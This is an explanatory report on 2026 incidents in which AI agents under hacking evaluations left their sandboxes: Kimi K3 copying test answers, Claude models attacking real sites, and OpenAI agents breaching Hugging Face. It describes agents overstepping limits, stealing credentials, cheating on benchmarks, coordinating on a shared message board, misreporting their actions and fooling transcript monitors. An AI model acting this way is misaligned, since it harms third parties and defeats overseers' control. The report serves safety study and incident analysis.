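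The Moonshot case was much milder. In early August, the American research firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped a test sandbox designed by AISI. The Star's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026) notes that the model didn't try to breach other companies. The sandbox blocked most websites but allowed the code-hosting site GitHub so that software packages could be maintained. The test's answers were publicly available there, and Kimi K3 downloaded them. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reports in *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) that AISI blamed the test's setup and Moonshot declined to comment.

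Kimi K3 cheated on a test, but it used a connection that the sandbox permitted, so Frontier Security's claim that the model broke out is too strong. The allowlist failed in the same way as in Anthropic's Cowork example.

### One evaluation firm, several developers

Irregular was the evaluation partner in all four of Anthropic's incidents and in those at Meta and Google. It had no reported part in the other two cases, a test that AISI ran itself and Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3.

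Irregular's involvement at OpenAI is less clear. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes a press report that lists OpenAI among the companies whose incidents involved the firm, but the passage doesn't specify which incident or what Irregular did. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agent found and exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, whereas configuration errors had left internet access open at Anthropic and Meta.

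Much of the trouble traces back to environments supplied by a single firm, so the incidents are weaker evidence than they might seem that developers everywhere set up their tests badly. An evaluation firm used by several developers carries the same risk as a service shared by many sandboxes. However, Anthropic, Meta and Google trained their models separately, and models from all three attacked real companies when the barrier was missing, which makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to a quirk of one company's training.

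Anthropic places only part of the blame on Irregular. It says either company could have checked the internet connections before testing began or read the transcripts and network logs more carefully.

### What one in 23,500 means

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. This low rate is not necessarily reassuring, because it depends on both how often a model gets the opportunity to attack a real system and how often it takes that opportunity.

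Call a run "exposed" if the internet connection is open, the intended way to the flag seems blocked, and the model comes across a real system that could pass for part of the exercise. If e is the share of runs that are exposed and a is the share of exposed runs in which the model attacks, then

e × a = 6 / 141,006.

Anthropic selected these runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but an open connection makes little difference if the model finds the flag where it is supposed to be. In most of the runs, the model probably never encountered a real target. If it encountered one in only ten runs, it attacked in 60% of them, whereas if it encountered one in 10,000, it attacked in 0.06%. Both are consistent with the overall rate of one in 23,500, so that rate is almost no help in predicting what a model will do once a barrier is missing.

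Four of the six runs came from a single exercise, in which a fictional company happened to share a name with a real one, so the six runs are not independent pieces of evidence. Estimating how readily Opus 4.7 attacks in that situation would require knowing how many times it took that exercise with the connection open, and neither of Anthropic's reports gives that number.

The incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. After finding the fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs, Anthropic ran a second search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times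 lower than the earlier rate, but only because most of the added transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity to reach real systems. If the search worked well, it is useful evidence that few serious incidents went unnoticed.

To test what models do when they can reach real systems, Anthropic built a simulation in which the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, which matches secondary reports. The 95% interval is about 75% to 87%. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 12%.

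These were new simulations, not repeats of the original incident as some reports describe them. They were run by an automated auditor, a program that builds the scenario around the model and tries to provoke bad behaviour, which Anthropic warns probably raises the rates. Whenever Mythos 5 acted harmfully, its reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake. In 76% of those runs it took the whole environment for a simulation, and in the rest it thought the infrastructure was real but the people or companies were bots or actors. Because nothing in these tests was real, its rate of harmful behaviour might be lower on the real internet, although it reasoned in much the same way during the original incident, when the systems were real.

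AISI's data may be a better guide for Mythos 5, because AISI's agents had real internet access and a hard task, and nobody was trying to provoke them. The rate was 9 in 43, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. That interval is too narrow, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI's faulty prompts may also have pushed the rate up.

The conditional figures of 21% and 82% don't apply to everyday use, where people rarely ask a model to hack anything, but both are thousands of times higher than one in 23,500. An operator deciding how carefully to check a test environment should assume that a model like Mythos 5 is quite likely to use any opening the check misses.

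### What the transcripts contained

Anthropic had no live monitoring of its evaluation logs when the incidents happened. The transcripts contained the evidence, often stated plainly, as when Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website. When Anthropic searched them, it found three incidents in about a day, the first of them from April. Live monitoring would also have had plenty of time to detect Mythos 5's plan, since the model took more than 1,300 actions between deciding to publish its package and publishing it.

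In its first review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, but the search missed a set that included the January incident.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring, which wasn't designed to watch the test, raised a live alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code proposal, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They didn't discover the full extent, 19 actions in 10 runs, until they went through the transcripts over the following hours and days with automated scans and expert readers. Some of that activity had started three days before the alert. The agent had turned to Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, so the alert might not have come when it did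 if those restrictions had been looser.

Anthropic later tested whether safeguards it already used elsewhere would have caught the first three incidents. The filters on its released models would have blocked all three, but they have to be off during these tests because the instructions for any hacking exercise trigger them almost at once. Claude Code's automatic reviewer would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because that model's attack looked much like an ordinary exercise.

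A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's chain of thought repeatedly described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that as true. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Removing the chain of thought isn't a general solution, because the same monitor caught the internal research model only after that model wrote that its actions were causing harm.

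## How OpenAI's agents got from a test environment into Hugging Face

Configuration errors had left internet access open at Anthropic and Meta, but OpenAI had blocked it. Between July 8 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test still found a route from their sandboxes to the internet and from there into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. They reached its production systems, which run the live service.

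### The environment as designed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find weaknesses in software and build working attacks on them. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the agents without the classifiers that its products use to block hacking. The agents also lacked the products' standing instructions and the second model that reviews risky actions. Without these safeguards, containment depended on the environment around the agents.

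The separate containers shared a package store, but their rules on network access varied because OpenAI used the same research environment for many kinds of work. Some runs had no tools or internet access, while others could read web pages through a central cache that controlled what they fetched. The ExploitGym runs had no direct internet access. In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called their environment "highly isolated" and said that installing packages was the only permitted use of the network.

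For the package store, OpenAI hosted its own instance of Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. The store downloaded packages from public sources on request and kept copies, so it had the internet connection that the containers lacked. It also served many runs at once. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains that the store didn't separate its users' activity, so an agent installing a package could notice what other agents had fetched.

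Agents in an earlier ExploitGym run had already broken into this store once, on June 26, by using a previously unknown flaw to turn the ordinary credential that many runs shared into an administrator credential. Over the next week they ran their own code inside the store, which became unavailable under the load on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the functions the agents had exploited and brought a rebuilt store online early on July 6. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. Just under 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent reached a public web page.

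The rebuild closed the holes OpenAI knew about, but every run could still contact the store, which could still contact the internet. JFrog later fixed several more flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with finding eight.

### From the container to the internet

The main events, with OpenAI's times except for the last, which is Hugging Face's, were as follows.

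| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, 00:06 | An agent reaches a public web page |
| July 9, 08:30 | Agents run code in another company's sandbox on the internet |
| July 10, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns internal information to an agent |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
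| July 12, early morning | Agents have deep access to several groups of Hugging Face machines |
| July 13, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face could recover |

The first barrier was the container. On July 9, two agents powered by the internal research model, the unreleased model behind most of the incident, independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. When the second agent tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine, OpenAI's network controls still blocked the connection.

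The agent then went through the package store. The store was only supposed to fetch packages, but it had another zero-day, a flaw its maker didn't yet know about, which let an agent send requests to outside addresses through the store and receive the responses. This was a sandbox escape in the strict sense. The agent may not have needed to break out of its container, because every container that installs packages needs to contact the store, and agents had reached the web a day earlier, apparently through the store.

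OpenAI's first account of this stage is slightly different, with the models moving through the research environment until they reach a machine with internet access. In the technical report of August 26, the store itself is the main way out. The later account is probably more accurate because it draws on five more weeks of investigation.

### From the internet to other people's accounts

The agents got past several logins by using working credentials that they found in public places. On July 9 they found a credential for an account at a storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, in an archive of a text-sharing site. The next day an agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's website. It checked that they allowed uploads and posted them to an improvised message board inside the package store, where other agents could get them.

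A customer of the cloud company Modal was running an application for CyberGym, another security benchmark, and had left it open to the internet without a login. The agents also exploited this application, and gained full control of the customer's container. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI's network controls, which they used as a base for the rest of the intrusion. Modal says its own platform was unharmed.

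### Inside Hugging Face

The 14 credentials belonged to ordinary users, so at first the agents could do only what users can do, such as upload datasets. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, using processes called workers. Workers have to open files from strangers inside the production network, where they have access to production credentials. To protect the company, a worker should treat an uploaded file purely as data, but the agents found flaws in the processing software that broke this rule. One flaw caused a worker to return internal information, including production credentials, which were on the message board 26 minutes later. Another let the agents run commands on the worker.

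Further barriers separated the worker from the machine it ran on, that machine from the rest of its cluster (a group of machines managed together), and one cluster from the next. The agents got through most of them with credentials they collected on the way, since a key found in one system often worked in another. On the evening of July 11, they had full control of at least one production machine. Around midnight, an agent used a stolen key to list about 54 connected destinations and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. OpenAI also describes this access as read-only, so the agent could apparently inspect the cluster but not yet change it. A few hours later, agents started highly privileged containers in connected clusters, which showed that they could change the infrastructure too. All this took under 13 hours from the first command on one worker.

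Hugging Face kept some of its private code behind a further barrier, a virtual private network (VPN) that only the company's own machines should be able to join. The agents had also found a key to the VPN, and they used it to enrol the Modal customer's sandbox, the outside computer they were using. The sandbox then counted as one of Hugging Face's own machines on the network. Within about two hours, the agents were downloading source code.

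### How much they reached

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code hosting and internal messaging, along with dozens of keys to outside services. On July 13 they changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which triggered an automatic run of their code. The request was closed, and nothing from it reached a release.

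Much less of this affected customers. According to the summary of the company's technical timeline, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents opened five customer datasets. Judging by their names and files, all five were related to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries. One of the private CyberGym files they downloaded was 731 megabytes, so the total amount of data was not necessarily small.

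Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, covers 17,613 actions from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, an average of one every 22 seconds. Activity peaked on the third day, July 11, when the agents first got into production. The company's investigators thought a human attacker could have found the same weaknesses. In the passage Willison quotes, they say the agents differed in how many paths they could test and how quickly they replaced the ones that failed.

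Some of Hugging Face's barriers held. One agent that had taken over a worker could look up the machine it was on, but the cluster refused its requests to list other resources or read stored secrets. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while it worked out what it could do.

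It is less clear whether the agents achieved their goal of doing well on ExploitGym by illegitimate means. OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. Wijk and colleagues disagree, at least for the period up to July 13. They think the agents were looking for a general way to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer and never found one.

### What each model did

OpenAI first described the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The prototype is about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and only a few employees used it.

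Agents running on this model took most of the actions in the incident. They found the ways out of OpenAI's environment, took over the Modal customer's container, discovered the 14 credentials, and carried out the main chain of steps inside Hugging Face, from the first worker to the VPN and the source code.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. The version in the test had reduced safeguards, unlike the commercial one. One of its agents checked that exposed Hugging Face credentials worked and used them to create a repository. Another repeated an earlier agent's attack, this time on a different worker, and the cluster refused its further requests. A third copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. A fourth used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset, and a fifth altered a repository at Organization 1.

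So Sol's agents mostly reused what the research model's agents had found. This doesn't show that Sol was more reluctant or couldn't have found it alone, because an agent has little reason to look for its own method once another has posted one that works. A fair comparison would need the number of runs each model made and, ideally, runs of Sol without the research model. The incident does show that a publicly available model, when its safeguards were reduced, would join an attack on a real company and could run code on its servers.

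### Other companies, and OpenAI itself

During the incident, the agents used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's July 28 update. They used one as a relay and staging point and one for storage, and only read from the other two. OpenAI has found no sign that the Organization 1 account led to anything beyond that account. The agents also sent requests and data through public paste sites, screenshot services and similar tools, without breaking into them. OpenAI found that agents had accessed a few more accounts during other evaluations.

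The damage to OpenAI's own systems was more serious. OpenAI treats it as separate because it didn't help the agents get into Hugging Face, but much of it went through the same package store. On July 9 an agent began trying to replace a trusted test program in the store with a version it controlled, in order to run code on the machine it had been assigned to attack. Running code there would have completed its task. The substitution worked, and any other run that requested the program could have received the agent's version, though OpenAI found no evidence that one did.

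On July 13, agents exploited another unknown flaw in the store and stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials. They left the key and related material in a part of the store that anyone inside could read. Six days later, in a different run, agents powered by another unreleased model found this material and used it to make themselves administrators again. That model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model at the time, but had different later training. Ending a run deletes its container but not what the run has left in a shared service, so a model with no reported part in the original theft could still use the stolen material.

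Also on July 19, agents broke out of a container in OpenAI's cloud and took control of the machine it ran on by adapting an existing attack that used a recently published kernel flaw. Agents gained administrator access to the cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products. While this was going on, at 17:34, an agent solved its assigned challenge by exploiting the intended kind of software flaw. Three minutes later, OpenAI's staff began shutting down the evaluation.

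### How the two companies' accounts compare

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before anyone outside OpenAI could have known whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous system was behind the attack, probably one built on a security-research tool. It didn't know which model the system used, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

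Hugging Face's disclosure is largely consistent with later reports. It correctly identified dataset processing as the point of entry and described the spread from a worker to several clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. OpenAI's later account of the draft code change is compatible with these findings, because the change was never released.

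In its disclosure, Hugging Face reported that both flaws in the processing software let the attacker run code. The company revised this account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline it published on July 27, reporting that one flaw exposed secrets and only the other let the attacker run code. OpenAI's report agrees with the revised account.

The accounts also differ on the number of attackers. Hugging Face's timeline refers to one, "the agent", while Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, estimate that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack largely from logs it recovered from the Modal customer's sandbox, and hundreds of runs sending commands through one sandbox may well look like a single attacker. Its disclosure had described a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes", which is closer to Wijk and colleagues' account.

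Hugging Face's record begins at 02:28 on July 9, six hours before OpenAI's first confirmed case of agents running code in that sandbox. The recovered logs include submissions to the CyberGym application as well as commands, so the earliest entries may show agents using the application before they had compromised it. By OpenAI's timings, the agents first obtained internal information from a worker on July 11, about two and a half days before the end, so the July 9 start does not mean that intruders were in Hugging Face's production systems for the whole five days.

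Where the accounts agree, they aren't always independent. Hugging Face's timeline relies on OpenAI's blog post for the escape from OpenAI's sandbox, and OpenAI contributed to the timeline. Better evidence comes from July 20, when OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account. The two companies found the same details in separate logs, which leaves little doubt that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

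The evidence is thinner for events inside OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give a formal start date of June 26, though nearly all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later. Their review did not cover the extent of the security damage. OpenAI's own report is therefore nearly the only source on the July 19 compromise.

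### Why blocking direct access wasn't enough

OpenAI's rule against direct internet access seems to have worked. It held in the one case where OpenAI describes an agent testing it directly, from a virtual machine the agent fully controlled. But the rule didn't cover indirect connections. The agent could contact the store, the store could contact the internet, and a flaw in the store let the agent reach the internet through it. OpenAI now calls such routes "transitive". To know what an agent can reach, an operator has to list every service the agent can contact, then everything those services can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. Each service on the list may block forwarded requests, but the isolation then depends on those blocks working.

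The number of runs makes this worse. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a usable flaw in the store. That risk is tolerable in a single run, but with 10,000 independent runs the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. Because the runs share a store, all the others could then use the same flaw.

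Agents also used a second permitted service, besides the package store, to get wider access than its operators intended. In May, agents doing unrelated research were allowed to view web content through the central cache. They used publicly exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face through the cache as well as read from it, and set up a relay there that fetched other pages for them. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

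Hugging Face's defences failed in much the same way. The workers that opened uploaded datasets stood between outsiders and the production network, just as the package store stood between the containers and the internet. The agents' base at Modal had no direct network path to Hugging Face's clusters, but the agents didn't need one at first. They uploaded a dataset, a worker inside the network opened it, and the results came back through the company's public interface and public datasets.

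The security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, regards the incident as an old mistake. The agents were isolated, but all of them could reach a shared component with network access, which Horatau considers simply bad design. Browser makers have long assumed that someone will eventually break their sandboxes, so they add further layers to limit the damage. Horatau is right about the design, and OpenAI had recently seen the problem demonstrated in the break-in of June 26. Still, getting from the containers to Hugging Face's source code required several previously unknown flaws, which the agents found and combined within days. The weakness in the layout might have gone unused for years if the containers had held ordinary software, but the agents exploited it less than two days after the rebuild.

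Removing the store's internet connection would have closed this route, but someone would have had to copy packages into the store beforehand, and an agent that needed a package that wasn't there would have been stuck. It also wouldn't have isolated the agents from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could leave messages in the store using only the permissions needed to install packages, so a store cut off from the internet could have carried the same messages.

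## Why agents cross the limits set for them

The flaws in OpenAI's package store made it possible for its agents to get out. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside investigators point to four main reasons why agents tried to cross their limits: impossible tasks, training that rewarded shortcuts, persistence over long runs, and a belief that their surroundings were simulated. At OpenAI, the agents' willingness to help one another also contributed.

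AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports how often models break the rules in capture-the-flag exercises. Each exercise allowed hacking within a defined scope, and no prompt encouraged cheating. A run counted as cheating if the model left that scope or took a prohibited action, whether or not it meant to deceive. A language model checked the reasoning and actions in each run, and researchers tested this monitor on cases they had identified by hand. It may still have missed some cheating, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

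Of the five models, GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 18%, so if the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concludes that training methods strongly influence the behaviour. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also found agents cheating in evaluations.

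Models' own accounts of their cheating are unreliable. When asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised actions in 40%. Much of the evidence about why models cheat comes from what they wrote while they worked, so it is probably incomplete.

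### Impossible tasks

Each task in ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents were working on, starts from a real flaw in a program and an input that triggers it. The agent has to turn the flaw into an attack that runs code without permission, and use it to retrieve a flag, as Wang, Schiller and colleagues explain in *ExploitGym* (2026). Some flaws don't allow this because, for example, they might only crash the program. Not every task has a proven solution, and the benchmark's creators acknowledge that some may be impossible. They later estimated that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard configuration, according to the blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*.

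OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had solved in many attempts. This seems to conflict with the benchmark creators' estimate, which implies that about 270 to 360 tasks are impossible. Different scoring may explain the gap. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the agent used the assigned flaw, which a second model judges from the transcript. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI didn't run that check, so a task that is impossible with the assigned flaw could count as solved if an agent got the flag through another one. This happened often in the benchmark's published tests, where GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120.

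The unsolved tasks dominated the agents' message board. Of the tasks discussed there, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved, which leaves 7% for the other 700. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group gives

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

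This is good evidence that being stuck led agents to the board, but some of the difference may arise because an agent that solves its task stops, while a stuck agent keeps working and has more time to come across the board. Being stuck also wasn't enough to make an agent join. If OpenAI spread its tens of thousands of agents evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents used the board.

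Agents had tried to get around limits before when their tasks were blocked. On May 8, during training, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't reach without internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through the package store. In one of AISI's exercises, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI believes the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

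Models differ greatly in what they do when they get stuck. In the published ExploitGym tests, Opus 4.7 often decided that a flaw was unusable and stopped. It averaged 14 minutes per task out of a possible two hours, compared with 102 minutes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic simulated ordinary programming and data work that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Claude Mythos 5 in 59%, but Claude Mythos 5.1 never did. When a task can't be done within the limits, a model has a reason to look for another way, but how far it goes seems to depend heavily on its training.

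### Training that rewards shortcuts

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. If a model earns a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking, training reinforces that behaviour too.

OpenAI found that agents had been rewarded for crossing limits in the training behind the Hugging Face incident. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could test inputs and compare the results. It used a flaw in the setup to access the original and copied it. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a locally run social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time. Both agents received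 a reward, so training reinforced breaking into the systems around them.

OpenAI then searched the chains of thought from past training. In one run that contributed to the internal research model, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more often as training went on. Cheating also rose over the training runs behind the incident, though most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

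One would expect a rising rate if the rewards were teaching the behaviour. But a model also becomes more capable during training, so it may just notice more opportunities for it. The only evidence here is OpenAI's own account, because Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the training.

In an experiment, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then put it through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, with an interval of roughly 26% to 52%. Eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a rising curve, because Anthropic deliberately changed the training. But it doesn't show how much accidental reward hacking contributed at OpenAI, because Anthropic had trained the variant to reward hack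 and had made the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill.

Anthropic's own training records are harder to interpret. Anthropic looked for biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a constraint and argues its way around it. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so the rewards don't seem to have made it more common. Anthropic found no single root cause.

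Anthropic had made some training tasks impossible on purpose and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. In simulated tests that scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8.

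### Persistence over long runs

The internal research model had been trained to persist, and the results reflected this. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Models that give up easily can solve fewer tasks. Opus 4.7, which often stopped early in the published tests, solved 7, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. But as OpenAI's agents kept working, they often turned to methods further outside the rules. OpenAI had given them a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than those in its products, and found that participation in the message board could rise with the amount of reasoning a model did on a task.

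One explanation is that a longer run offers more chances to overstep, even if the agent's inclination at each step stays the same. Another is that an agent's own activity makes it more inclined to continue. Anthropic found support for the second explanation when it restarted Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 55% after one more turn of its own activity and 40% after three.

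The original run had nearly 1,900 actions, so three extra turns would barely matter if only its length counted. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and its internal research model. If the effect is general, a rule an operator states once at the start may have little influence hours later.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted

OpenAI's agents were told to use only the assigned flaw, and they discussed this restriction at length, so forgetting it doesn't explain why they broke it. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their own actions, or those of other agents, were unintended. The researchers found no agent that had decided the attack on Hugging Face was part of its task.

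A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected. Such concerns rarely had much effect. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

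OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about what the agents hoped to gain. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had found a way to work out their flags without solving the tasks. But they had read Wang and colleagues' paper and expected a judge to check whether they had used the assigned flaw. They thought a correct flag wouldn't count unless they could also fool the judge, so they attacked Hugging Face to get private records of other ExploitGym runs, which they hoped would show them how. If Wijk and colleagues are right that OpenAI never switched the judge on, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

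Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents joined. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for around 60% of the agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. They also warn that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent may want another run's records for either reason.

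If 97 agents had one motive and 89 had the other, at least 86 had both, so the dispute is mostly about which mattered more. Wijk and colleagues' account seems more plausible, because many agents were already confident that their task was impossible and had little reason to expect a solution anywhere. Which motive mattered more affects how to prevent a repetition, since hiding published solutions would do little to stop an agent that wants to know how the scorer works. Removing impossible tasks would help with both motives.

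### Mistaken belief or disregard

Anthropic's models mostly gave a different explanation for their actions, that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. It considered the belief arguably reasonable, given the prompts and how realistic the targets in hacking exercises often are. It therefore saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure.

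In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models' reasoning was biased and they recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company also conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Anthropic still regards the configuration error as the immediate cause, but it now thinks a well-behaved model would have acted differently once the error had let it out.

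One way to tell whether a model is mistaken or is disregarding the evidence is to change the evidence and see what the model does. A model that attacks only because it thinks the target is fake should become more cautious when the target looks real, and it should give consistent answers about what it believes. Mythos 5 did poorly on both measures.

Anthropic first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system, while the original model had clearly described only 1% that way. Some of this gap may come from differences in setup rather than bias, because researchers asked the copies the question directly and the copies hadn't read a prompt saying there was no internet access.

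Reruns of the incident are more convincing because they keep the earlier context and change only the evidence. Anthropic added signs that the network was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious package. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on to act outside its sandbox in about 45%, as before. Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

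The model's answers to questions were inconsistent too. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers told it that operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Soon after it settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating. Anthropic also found hints of unspoken doubt in the model's internal activity, but considers them inconclusive.

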